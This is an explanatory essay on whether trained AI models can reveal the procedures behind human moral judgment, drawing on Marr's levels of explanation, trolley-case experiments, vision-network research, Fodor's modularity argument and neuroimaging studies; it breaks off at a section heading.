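# Can AI models reveal the algorithms behind human moral judgment?

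## What it means to look for the algorithm behind moral judgment

A moral judgment is a person's verdict that an act or an agent is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Some psychologists treat moral judgment as a computation in which a series of mental steps turns information about an event into a verdict, and they want to know what those steps are. Artificial intelligence (AI) models can now also turn a description of an event into a verdict, and researchers disagree about how much these models can reveal about the steps people take.

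The speed of moral judgment is one reason to suspect that it follows a procedure that runs without much deliberation. In *Moral Judgments*, the psychologist Bertram Malle (2021) describes an experiment in which people saw words for actions and decided whether each action was morally wrong. Almost 80% of them could answer in under half a second on average. At that pace they made errors on nearly a third of the words, but the error rates fell to 10–12% when the time limit rose to 800 milliseconds. A single word is easier to judge than a story about a new situation. Malle estimates that judgments of blame, which draw on more information, take about 1.6 seconds.

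People's verdicts on unfamiliar situations also fall into patterns. Much of the evidence comes from vignettes, short written stories in which participants judge an act. The best known are the trolley cases. In the switch case, which Bartels (2008) traces to the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway train car will kill five workers unless someone flips a switch to send it down a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, from Judith Jarvis Thomson, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge onto the tracks. Both acts sacrifice one person to save five, yet most people accept flipping the switch and reject the push. The legal scholar John Mikhail (2023) presents an early experiment in which judgments of the two cases differed far more than chance would explain, even with only 40 participants.

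One principle that fits this split is the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, but not as a means to that end. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) presented a series of such dilemmas to a large online sample. Participants' judgments were consistent with the doctrine and varied little with gender, age or education.

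People who judge in line with a principle often cannot state it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, examined three principles: that harm by action is worse than harm by omission, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm with physical contact is worse than harm without it. They asked participants to justify pairs of verdicts that conformed to each principle. A justification was sufficient if it named a factual difference between the two cases and stated or implied that the verdict rested on it. According to a review by Guglielmo (2015), *Moral judgment as information processing*, 19% of justifications were insufficient for the action principle, 40% for the contact principle, and 68% for the means principle.

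This means that asking people how they judge will not settle how they do it. Psychologists have to infer the procedure from behavior, as they do for most of what the mind does quickly. But none of this shows that people use the doctrine of double effect, because verdicts can agree with a principle that plays no part in producing them. Malle also thinks it unreasonable to expect ordinary people to defend a norm by citing philosophical doctrine.

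### Marr's three levels

Researchers use a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr to define what would count as finding the procedure. His *Vision* (1982) separates three levels of explanation for any system that processes information. Marr illustrates them with a supermarket cash register.

An explanation at the computational level states what a machine does and why. A cash register, for example, adds prices because addition is the only operation that fits what people expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for them in two piles should leave the total unchanged, and returning an item should cancel its price.

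An explanation at the algorithmic level describes how the machine adds, by specifying a representation of numbers (such as Arabic or binary numerals) and the steps the machine performs on it, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds nine. The third level, implementation, concerns the physical parts. A cash register and a child with a pencil may use the same algorithm even though they are physically very different.

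The levels constrain one another only loosely, so several algorithms can usually perform the same computation. Marr and Tomaso Poggio, for example, devised two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, both based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception counted against one and in favour of the other. Such experiments can help distinguish between algorithms because, in Marr's words, "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when they run short of information or reach the limits of their performance.

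For moral judgment, a computational-level theory would describe which features of an act lead to which verdict and what purpose judging that way serves. An algorithmic-level theory would describe how a person represents the act and how their mind then processes that representation. Marr thought the computational level was more important because an algorithm is easier to understand once we know what problem it solves, but knowing only which acts get which verdicts is not enough to identify the algorithm.

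### Two procedures with the same verdicts

As a toy example of this gap, suppose a judge looks at only two features of an act, whether it did harm and whether the agent intended harm. Procedure A gives 2 points for harm and 3 for intent, and returns "wrong" if the total is 5 or more. Procedure B checks for intent first. If there is none, it returns "not wrong" and stops. Otherwise it checks for harm, and returns "wrong" only if it finds some.

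| Harm | Intent | Total in A | Verdict of A | What B checks | Verdict of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | not wrong | intent | not wrong |
| yes | no | 2 | not wrong | intent | not wrong |
| no | yes | 3 | not wrong | intent, then harm | not wrong |
| yes | yes | 5 | wrong | intent, then harm | wrong |

A researcher who collected a million yes-or-no verdicts on these four cases still couldn't tell which procedure had produced them. Both procedures would predict the verdicts perfectly, but at least one of them is not the one the judge used. This problem, where several different mechanisms fit the same data equally well, is called underdetermination.

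Other kinds of data, such as response times, can help. If every check takes time, B should answer faster when intent is absent, because it makes one check instead of two, while A should take equally long in all four cases. But this prediction assumes that A always makes both checks. A version of A that reads intent first could also stop when intent is absent, because the total can't reach 5 without those 3 points, and its response times would then look just like B's.

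Cases where intent and harm vary by degree give a better test. Suppose intent runs from 0 to 1, and A awards 3 points times the degree of intent plus 2 points for each unit of harm. B needs a cut-off for when intent counts as present, say one half. For an act with two units of harm and intent of one third, A computes 4 + 1 = 5 and returns "wrong", while B returns "not wrong" because intent is below the cut-off. With one unit of harm and intent of 0.8, A's score is only 4.4, so it returns "not wrong", while B returns "wrong". The verdicts differ because A lets a large harm make up for weak intent, whereas B never returns "wrong" when intent is below the cut-off.

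Neither procedure is a serious theory of how people judge, because people readily condemn a failed attempt to hurt someone. Malle reports that people consistently rank the four combinations in the order no violation, accident, attempted harm, intentional harm. A's totals of 0, 2, 3 and 5 follow the same order, while B has no totals to rank. This is only weak evidence for something like A, because any procedure that gives weight to both features, and more to intent, would produce the same ranking.

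Psychologists face the same choice with real theories. Cushman (2008) observed that researchers had assumed for decades, often without saying so, that a single process combines information about cause and intention. Two of the paper's experiments tested an alternative in which separate processes evaluate cause and intention and then compete to determine the verdict.

### What information people use, and how they process it

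Guglielmo's review divides the psychological theories in much the same way. Information models specify which features of an event shape a moral judgment, and processing models specify the psychological processes that generate it. Guglielmo compares the two to a traveler's direction and means of transport, since evidence about one does not settle the other.

Cushman's work is a good example of an information model. In one vignette, Jenny is welding next to a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman independently varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would do so, and whether the partner got burned. Judgments of how wrongly Jenny acted depended on her desire and belief and hardly at all on the outcome, while judgments of blame depended on all three. These results are solid evidence about which information affects these judgments, but they are compatible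 with many ways of combining it.

The best-known processing models contrast intuition with reasoning. Jonathan Haidt holds that quick intuitions cause most moral judgments and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards. Joshua Greene attributes judgments about rights and duties to emotional intuition, and judgments that favour the greater good to controlled reasoning. Both theories concern process, but they are more abstract than an algorithm in Marr's sense, because "intuition" refers to a style of processing without specifying its steps.

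The Path Model of Blame, which Malle developed with Guglielmo and others, comes closer. Like Procedure B, it has a fixed order. A person first detects that something bad has happened, then considers whether an agent caused it, and then whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, the person considers the agent's reasons. If not, the person considers whether the agent could and should have prevented the event, so an agent can still be blamed for an accident. Guglielmo and Malle found that when people learn of a bad event and can ask for more information, they ask for it in this order, even under strong time pressure. This supports the model, but people may not weigh facts that a story has already given them in the same order as they request them.

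Rival theories predict other sequences. Mark Alicke proposes that a spontaneous negative reaction comes first and influences what people then conclude about cause and intention. Joshua Knobe proposes that an initial sense that something is good or bad helps shape the judgment that it was intentional. Guglielmo therefore highlights timing as something experiments could test to decide between the models, much as response times might distinguish A from B.

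The algorithm's output has to be defined as carefully as its input, because different kinds of moral judgment may well come from different algorithms. Malle distinguishes evaluations of good and bad, judgments about what norms permit or forbid, judgments of wrongness, and judgments of blame, and there is some evidence that people do not treat them as interchangeable. In one study of the switch case, 65% of participants called flipping the switch permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a comparable group should have called it morally wrong, but 49% did. Other studies that Malle cites found no such gap. In *Mental States*, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) also argue that the weight people give to an agent's mind varies with the kind of judgment and the situation.

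### Models from AI and the "computational ethics" programme

Most formal theories in this field have been hand-written models. A researcher chooses the variables and the rule that combines them, as in Procedure A, and fits at most a few numbers to data. AI offers learned models, whose behaviour comes mainly from training.

The usual kind of model is a neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a transformed value to the next layer. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A network trained on people's choices can learn to predict new choices without anyone writing down a rule, so researchers can't simply read off the rule it uses.

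A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of a text from what comes before it. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Given a vignette and a question, it gives a verdict and, if asked, a justification. Its training text contains an enormous amount of human moral discussion, which makes its verdicts interesting to psychologists but hard to interpret. A match with human answers does not by itself make either sort of network a hypothesis about the mind, just as A's perfect score on the four cases did not show that the judge was adding up points.

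*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), by a large group of psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists, makes the fullest case for bringing the two fields together. The group complains that many theories of moral judgment exist only in words and make only qualitative predictions, such as that people will choose one option more often in some circumstances than in others. They want theories written as algorithms that turn a specific input into a precise output, such as a particular moral judgment. They follow the example of Marr's approach to vision, in which the study of sight and the building of machines that see each contributed ideas to the other.

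One of their examples is a procedure for judging new acts that no established rule covers, by asking in effect "what if everyone did that?" It has three steps: consider how many people would want to do the act and be able to, estimate the consequences if all of them did, and convert that estimate mathematically into a degree of moral acceptability. A programmer could program a computer to follow these steps, and a psychologist could test whether people's verdicts change when the numbers do.

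Work on AI might also help to explain human moral judgment. In an epidemic, for example, hospital staff must decide who gets a ventilator, and the written rules leave room for discretion. Awad and colleagues suggest training a learning algorithm on past allocation decisions to find factors that the official criteria omit but that seem to have influenced the staff. Programming a machine to make these decisions would then force people to spell out principles they had been applying without noticing. The proposal is sensible, but a factor that helps predict the decisions may not be one the staff considered, because it may merely be correlated with whatever they did respond to.

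Awad and colleagues use the word "algorithm" more loosely than Marr does, applying it to rules, formulas, computational models and learning processes. They mainly require a precise transformation of input into output, and procedures A and B both provide one. A project can therefore succeed by the standards of "computational ethics" without finding the algorithm in Marr's narrower sense.

Later work by Levine and others addresses both levels. *Resource-rational contractualism* starts from the premise that morality exists to guide choices in which people depend on one another. According to the theory, everyone affected would ideally negotiate an agreement, but since that is usually impractical, people use mental shortcuts that approximate what they would have agreed. The purpose of morality belongs to Marr's computational level, and the shortcuts belong to the algorithmic level. *The challenge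 of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a published commentary, challenges the theory's account of the shortcuts. It disputes that computational capacity alone determines which process a person uses, and suggests that the processes may be less hierarchical than the theory proposes.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in their programme may neglect moral concepts that resist formal treatment, and that the people likely to dominate the field come mostly from rich Western democracies.

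Descriptive ethics studies what people believe to be right and wrong and how they arrive at those beliefs, while normative ethics tries to determine what is right. Their answers can conflict. A German commission on self-driving cars ruled that a car must not use the ages of potential victims to decide whom to save, but surveys found the public typically willing to spare the young over the old. A correct account of the algorithm behind this preference would explain why people have it, and the commission could accept that explanation without changing its rule. Guglielmo urges psychologists to drop the normative question from their studies entirely. He notes that people who let outcomes affect blame are accused of "outcome bias", yet on a strictly consequentialist view they would be wrong to consider anything else.

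## Why moral judgment is harder to reverse-engineer than vision

Proponents of "computational ethics" hope to repeat what researchers achieved with vision. In the 2010s, neuroscientists found that artificial networks trained only to recognise objects could also predict activity in the brains of monkeys and people. Awad and colleagues present the resemblance between such networks and the visual system as one of the successes of Marr's approach. Moral judgment differs from vision in ways that may prevent a similar success, although some of the differences matter less than they first seem to.

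### What worked in vision

When a monkey or a person looks at an object, signals travel through the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to simple edges, while activity in IT is enough to identify an object despite changes in its position, size and angle. By the early 2010s researchers had good models of V1 but poor ones of V4 and IT.

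In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked for networks that were good at recognising objects, rather than fitting a model to neurons, and then checked whether those networks resembled the brain. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed thousands of images of animals, boats, faces and other objects against unrelated backgrounds. They scored several thousand candidate networks on how accurately each network's output revealed an object's category, and on how well a weighted sum of its output units predicted each IT site's response to new images. Networks that were better at recognising objects tended to predict IT responses better, with a correlation of 0.55 among networks with random settings and 0.78 among networks optimised for recognition.

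The team then built a stronger network that matched human performance on the same images. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the variation left after accounting for random differences between viewings), nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. The layer below predicted 51.7% of the variance in V4. The team fitted only the weights in the final sum to neural data. A hypothetical model given every object's correct category predicted IT less accurately than the network did, so category information alone does not explain the network's accuracy.

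Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, reached a similar result by another method. For every pair of images, they measured how much the brain's responses differed, then compared this pattern of differences with the patterns in 37 model representations. A deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs came closest to IT. None of its layers reached the noise ceiling, the best score a model could achieve given the noise in the data. The network reached it only after the researchers recombined its features to sharpen divisions such as animate versus inanimate, and weighted them to fit IT.

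The order of processing also seemed to match. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Güçlü and van Gerven, 2014) found that deeper layers of a network corresponded to later areas of the human ventral stream. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) used brain scans to link a network's early layers to areas at the back of the brain and its later layers to areas further forward.

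These results suggested that researchers could train a network on a task the brain must solve, then look inside the network for the brain's intermediate steps.

### The dispute over what the networks explain

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) disputes the claim that deep neural networks are the best models of biological vision. The claim is based on how accurately the networks classify photographs and how well they predict human errors and brain signals. But a network can do well on all of these while using quite different features of the image from the ones people use. Bowers and colleagues want modellers to stop competing over who predicts best and instead explain the results of experiments that vary one factor at a time to test a hypothesis.

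One such experiment used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, report that people almost always went by shape and said "cat". Networks trained on a standard set of photographs had a strong bias towards texture, from 57% to 83% depending on their design. In another study, most networks' accuracy fell from 70–80% to below 20% when objects appeared at angles chosen to confuse them, though people recognised the examples easily. In a comparison of 52 networks with 90 people, agreement about which images were hard was only about half as high between people and even the best networks as it was among people. Wichmann and Geirhos concluded that the networks were "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how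 people recognise objects.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) were more hopeful than Bowers and colleagues. Their reply, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, pointed out that some newer networks had already become as sensitive to shape as people are. It added that for many of the tasks on which networks fail, no traditional model that can take an actual image as input succeeds either. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended the networks as a general framework that can cover many psychological phenomena at once.

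The argument has continued in 2026. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) repeats the complaint that a good match is weak evidence for a shared mechanism unless the method could have shown the claim to be false. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) proposes comparing models with brains on more than prediction scores. The recipe still produces results, however. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) used it to predict how IT changes when macaques learn new objects, which is a harder test than predicting a fixed set of responses.

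The match between network layers and brain areas has become less secure. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on human brain activity in V1 to V4. A network with a separate branch for each area could predict that activity without learning a hierarchy. Hardly anyone disputes that goal-trained networks predict visual responses well, but researchers still disagree about how much of the brain's procedure they have found. Research on moral judgment would start with the same uncertainty and face several further difficulties.

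### No answer key

Yamins and colleagues knew which object each image contained because they had put it there. This gave them a ground truth for training networks, a correct answer that did not depend on anyone's judgment. Nobody can supply such an answer for whether it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge. The same difficulty arises even when there is an obvious quantity to maximise, as in Awad and colleagues' example of matching kidney donors with patients. A program can maximise the number of transplants, but several allocations may reach that maximum while giving the kidneys to different people, and the count does not determine which of them is fair.

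The obvious substitute is to train a network on people's verdicts. This is workable, but predicting verdicts after such training is less striking than the vision result, in which the networks of Yamins and colleagues predicted the responses of neurons they had never been fitted to. To be comparably impressive, a network trained on verdicts would have to predict something it wasn't trained on, such as how long people take to answer or how their verdicts shift under time pressure.

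Psychologists need to know what problem moral judgment solves for the people who make it, not what the moral truth is. This is a question at Marr's computational level. One candidate, from resource-rational contractualism, is the problem of finding what everyone affected would have agreed to. A researcher could in principle train a network to do that in simulated bargaining.

Vision scientists also had to guess the task. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks trained on many visual tasks by how well they predict the activity of neurons in V1 and V4. To study the dorsal stream, another part of the visual system, Patrick Mineault and others compared networks trained to recognise actions with networks trained to estimate the viewer's own movement. According to *STSBench*, a 2026 dataset paper, they concluded that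 this stream is optimised for estimating self-motion. Each choice of task was a hypothesis that recordings from neurons helped to test. Moral psychologists could test rival accounts of morality's purpose in the same way, but they would need a training environment for each account and data detailed enough to tell the resulting networks apart.

### Stories about minds

A vision network takes pixels as input, but most experiments on moral judgment use a vignette, where what matters is often something nobody could see, such as what the agent believed or wanted. Hand-written models such as Procedure A don't have to infer this from the text, because a researcher has already decided whether the agent intended harm. Wichmann and colleagues value vision models that take the image itself as input because they are easier to prove wrong. Language models can now take the story itself as input, so this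 obstacle is far smaller than it was ten years ago.

The remaining difficulty is that the writer of a vignette has already picked out the facts that matter and may have stated the agent's beliefs outright, whereas in ordinary life people have to work these out. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) tried to keep their stories closer to experience by describing only observable behaviour, writing that characters "see" things but never that they "know" them.

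Even when a story states every fact, the reader still has to interpret it. DeScioli and colleagues describe a pair of trolley cases by Mikhail in which the side track loops back to the main line, so that diverting the train saves five people only if something heavy on the loop slows it down. In one version the heavy thing is a man, and in the other it is an object with a man standing in front of it. One man dies and five people live in both versions, yet 52% of participants judged diverting the train impermissible in the first and 38% in the second. To respond to this difference, a reader has to reconstruct the agent's plan and see what part the man's death plays in it. An account of moral judgment that takes the plan as given leaves out much of the algorithm.

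### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a general reason to expect reverse-engineering to succeed with perception and fail with judgment. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perceptual systems are largely sealed off from the rest of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. A scientist can study a system like this without studying everything else the person believes.

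Fodor thought that the central processes by which people decide what to believe differ from vision in two ways. Any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other, and how well a new belief is supported depends on features of the whole set of beliefs, such as its simplicity. A theory of these processes would have to explain how people find what is relevant among everything they know. Fodor expected cognitive science to make little progress on this, and half-jokingly proposed a law that the more global a process is, the less anybody understands it.

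Moral judgment looks global in this sense, because no one could list the relevant facts in advance. For example, whether it is wrong to give a child a biscuit may depend on an allergy, a promise to a parent, who owns the biscuit, or something the giver heard last week.

But parts of moral judgment look more like perception. People still judge it wrong to push the man off the footbridge even though they know that five deaths are worse than one, much as they still see the illusion after measuring it. They can judge some acts in about half a second, and they often cannot state the principle their verdicts fit. Fodor counted speed and limited conscious access among the marks of a sealed-off system. These observations could be reconciled if moral judgment has two stages. People may draw on beliefs of any kind to work out what happened and why, and a narrower procedure may then turn that description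 into a verdict. If so, Fodor's argument applies mainly to the first stage, and the second may be open to study.

The description of an act and the moral verdict on it may not be fully separate. DeScioli and colleagues cite a growing body of research in which people's moral judgments affect what they conclude about intention, cause and harm. Information would then flow from the verdict back to the description, and a model with two separate stages would be wrong.

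Language models can use almost any fact in their input or learned in training. Fodor doubted that familiar kinds of computation could do this, and that doubt is now hard to sustain. His pessimism about understanding such processes is less affected. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, quote the physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand", but creating something does not guarantee understanding it, and engineers have created networks they only partly understand.

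### What a complete moral evaluation would cost

If anything might be relevant, a finite mind has to leave most of it out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, try to make this precise. They represent a moral situation as a network of entities, usually people, joined by links wherever the state of one directly affects another. An action changes the state of some entities, and the effects spread along the links step by step. At each step the situation has a welfare score, U, which adds up how each entity is faring and how each linked pair is getting on. The full moral value of a course of action is the sum of these scores over all future time:

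M = U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The best course of action is the one with the highest M.

No finite agent can carry out this calculation directly for a situation of realistic size, because it would have to track every entity and link, follow the effects for ever, and compare every possible sequence of actions. So the agent simplifies in two ways. It can reduce breadth, the number of entities plus the number of links it represents, by grouping entities together, but it must then treat the entities in a group alike. It can also limit depth, the number of steps it looks ahead.

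In the simplest version of the theory, the cost of evaluating a situation with breadth b and depth H is

cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. The first term is the cost of representing the situation and the second is the cost of working out what happens next. With a fixed budget, more breadth means less depth. Suppose all three constants equal 1 and the budget is 150. An agent that represents ten people and fifteen links has a breadth of 25 and can look five steps ahead. If it lumps the same people into two groups with one link between them, its breadth falls to 3 and it can look 49 steps ahead.

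Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a social media platform that has two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. Moderators can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause resentment that fades slowly. The table gives the total value of each policy at different depths; values nearer zero are better.

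| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions all three users, and one who looks ten steps ahead sanctions only the extremists, which is the better policy in the long run. Too little breadth leads to the same mistake, because a moderator who puts the extremists and the connector into one group has to treat them alike, however far ahead they look.

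On this account, people with the same values can disagree because they save mental effort in different ways. Kanwal and colleagues even describe ethical theories this way, though they call their descriptions caricatures. Utilitarianism, for example, uses limited effort to include many people, while contractualism uses that effort to consider the objections of a few people in depth. This is worrying for anyone trying to reverse-engineer moral judgment, because there may be no single procedure to find. People may use a range of shortcuts and choose between them depending on the time and information they have.

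The formalism explains why people need shortcuts better than it explains which ones they use. It requires infinite depth, but distant steps add little. If γ is 0.9, everything after the first fifty steps carries about half a percent of the total weight. The number of possible plans is a bigger problem. With three actions available at each step, there are 243 five-step plans and about 2.4 × 10²³ 49-step plans, and the simple formula for the amount of computation leaves out the search through them. Kanwal and colleagues note that this search can stay manageable when interactions are local enough.

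The formalism also assumes a ground truth, since someone has to stipulate the welfare score before the calculation can begin. It has no separate term for the agent's intention, which has a large effect on human verdicts. Kanwal and colleagues count reasoning about intentions as a form of depth when they review the psychology, but in their equations depth only means looking further ahead.

### Brain stages and animal models

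Before they had neural network models, vision scientists knew roughly the order in which brain areas process what we see. They could also record from neurons in each area in macaques, which recognise objects much as people do. Such recordings are still useful. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* uses a network matched to macaque recordings to help reconcile conflicting evidence about what brain damage does in the two species.

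Moral psychologists have no comparable sequence of stages, and they know of no animal that makes moral judgments as humans do. They rely mostly on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow and is too slow to show the order of events within a single judgment. In some fMRI studies, moral choices activated parts of the frontal lobes and the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), an area behind the ear, more than factual or grammatical choices did. Other studies found the opposite in the same regions.

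Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), who review these findings in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, argue that earlier studies often compared tasks that differed in much more than their moral content. To avoid this, they had 53 students in Zurich make moral and perceptual choices about the same pictures. The students first rated 73 pictures of scenes such as robberies and sports matches for how serious a moral violation each one showed and how much of a grey frame it covered. Then, in the scanner, they saw pairs of pictures and had three seconds to choose either the one with the worse violation or the one that covered more of the frame. The researchers had selected and edited the pictures so that moral seriousness and size were unrelated.

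Conflict was 100% minus the percentage-point difference between the two pictures, so a pair with moral ratings of 60% and 32% had a conflict of 72%. Higher moral conflict made moral choices slower and less accurate, while differences in size had no detectable effect on them. The reverse held for perceptual choices.

Zhu and colleagues described the students' choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. They compared four versions, and the same one fitted both kinds of choice best. In that version, evidence builds up faster when the pictures differ more, and the threshold stays constant. Students who were more cautious in one task tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.54 between their thresholds.

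Brain activity differed between the two kinds of conflict, and no region responded significantly to both. As moral conflict increased, activity rose in the rear part of the right TPJ and in two frontal areas. As perceptual conflict increased, activity rose in visual areas and fell in the left TPJ and the front part of the right TPJ. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of choice are similar at the algorithmic level but that the brain implements them differently.

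This is a careful comparison, but the shared algorithm covers only the last step. The drift-diffusion model takes the seriousness of each violation from the student's own ratings and describes how people compare them. It doesn't explain how someone looks at a robbery and arrives at 60%. Zhu and colleagues draw the same distinction and leave the construction of moral value to future work. Their scoring also has the ground-truth problem, because they counted a perceptual choice as correct if the chosen picture really was larger, but a moral choice as correct if it agreed with the same student's earlier ratings.

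The difference in brain activity may reflect social understanding in general rather than morality in particular, because judging a violation, unlike estimating an area, requires working out what people are doing to one another. Zhu and colleagues avoided social control tasks, such as judging the gender or race of a face, because these might themselves prompt moral thoughts. A task about a morally neutral feature of the interactions would help to separate moral judgment from general social understanding.

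Without a brain map, moral psychologists lose a valuable independent check on the intermediate steps of moral judgment, but they can still test their theories if those theories make different predictions about behaviour. Marr and Poggio's two algorithms for matching images, for example, could be told apart by experiments on perception alone. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also argue that a map does not reveal a mechanism at any scale. Their example is face recognition, where researchers had located the relevant areas in people and monkeys and recorded from the neurons there but still lacked a definitive model of the computation. Large parts of higher visual cortex remain poorly understood, according to *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, a paper from June 2026.

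### Differences between people and cultures

People disagree far more about what is wrong than about whether a photograph shows a cat. In the first experiment by DeScioli and colleagues, 46 of 151 American students saw nothing wrong with littering, whether the character did it actively or merely let it happen, while none said the same of theft. Cultures also differ, for instance in how much weight they give to purity or authority. If researchers average over people who disagree, the resulting model may not describe how any actual person judges.

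However, different verdicts can come from the same algorithm. Two people might both add up points for harm and intent, as in Procedure A, and differ only in how many points they give to each. Or they might use the same rule but disagree about the facts. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, one form of model fitted participants' choices, using each person's own ratings and a separate set of numbers for each person. Modelling individuals this way avoids the problem of averaging, but it needs a lot of data from each person. Zhu and colleagues collected 320 choices per student, and all the students came from two universities in one city. More data could settle whether the same form of model would also fit people from very different cultures.

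### One process or many

A deeper worry is that "moral judgment" may not name a single kind of process. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher and one of the researchers behind "computational ethics", and the neuroscientist Thalia Wheatley argue this in *Are Moral Judgments Unified?* (2014). They consider six things that might unite all moral judgments: their content, how they feel, their force, their form, their function and the brain mechanisms behind them. A feature could justify general claims about moral judgment only if all moral judgments shared it and other judgments did not. They find no such feature and recommend studying smaller, carefully defined groups of judgments.

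DeScioli and colleagues offer evidence on the other side. They asked whether people's leniency towards omissions and towards side effects, known mostly from stories about killing, also appears for other offences, including theft, cheating, flag-burning, cannibalism and prostitution. In one pair of stories, Tina takes heroin pills as a means of relieving a backache. Tracy wants only aspirin, but her two aspirin pills are mixed up with two heroin pills and she swallows all four, so taking heroin is a side effect.

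In the first experiment, students rated omissions as less wrong than actions for all twelve offences, though the difference for marijuana use was not quite statistically significant. The results were less consistent when the comparison was between a violation used as a means and one that was a side effect. Ratings differed significantly for six of the twelve offences in a second experiment and for eight in a third, which had a larger online sample. But when participants in the third experiment had to say which version was worse, for every offence a majority chose the one where the violation was a means, from 58% for group sex to 92% for polluting the ocean.

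DeScioli and colleagues conclude that one system probably computes wrongness for many kinds of behaviour, because separate systems seem unlikely to have each evolved the same two quirks. The evidence for omissions is fairly strong. The evidence for side effects depends heavily on a forced choice that had no option for "equally wrong". DeScioli and colleagues reply that people who saw no difference should have split evenly. This is a fair answer, but a forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a large majority.

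These results are weaker evidence against Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley's view than they may seem. The two patterns are common to many moral judgments, but the experiments don't show that they are unique to moral judgment. People might distinguish acts from omissions, and means from side effects, whenever they assess what someone has done, including a chess move or a business decision. A general system for understanding actions could then pass the same information to several moral processes. DeScioli and colleagues also varied the type of offence but always asked about wrongness and punishment, so their results cannot show whether wrongness, blame and permissibility share an algorithm.

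If moral judgment is not a single process, that would be a reason to model only part of it. Vision is not a single process either, and Wichmann and Geirhos limit their assessment to the rapid classification of objects, leaving out judging distances, recognising individual faces and guiding movement. A model of how people assign blame for accidents would be an achievement similar to a model of rapid object classification, even if it did not cover judgments about promises or incest.

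### Which obstacles are matters of principle

No instrument could measure wrongness, even in principle, the way Zhu and colleagues measured the area of a picture. So researchers can't train a network to be morally accurate and then check whether it resembles people, but they can still train networks on people's verdicts, or on a task they suspect morality exists to solve.

Fodor's argument would be just as serious if it applied to the whole path from story to verdict. Experiments could investigate whether it does by finding out which beliefs can change a verdict once a person has settled on what the agent did, knew and intended. The limits described in *Bounded Morality* are also permanent, but they constrain the mind making the judgment more than the scientist studying it. A mind that has to use shortcuts may even be easier to model than one that could consider everything.

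The other obstacles are mostly practical. Language models have already made it easier to turn a story into a representation, and larger samples with more judgments per person would help with variation. There may never be an animal model, and without one researchers will rarely be able to record from single neurons during a moral judgment. They would then have to rely mainly on behaviour to tell rival algorithms apart.

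## When a trained model can count as a hypothesis about the mind

Researchers who train a network on moral material may want to predict people's verdicts, to show that a learner could acquire some moral capacity from a certain kind of data, or to explain how people reach their verdicts. The network serves as a hypothesis about the mind only for the last aim, which requires much more evidence than the other two. In *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, a review of how cognitive scientists use language models, Ong (2024) points out that one experiment can serve all three aims. Researchers can therefore easily collect evidence for one claim and then make another.

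### Three uses of a learned model

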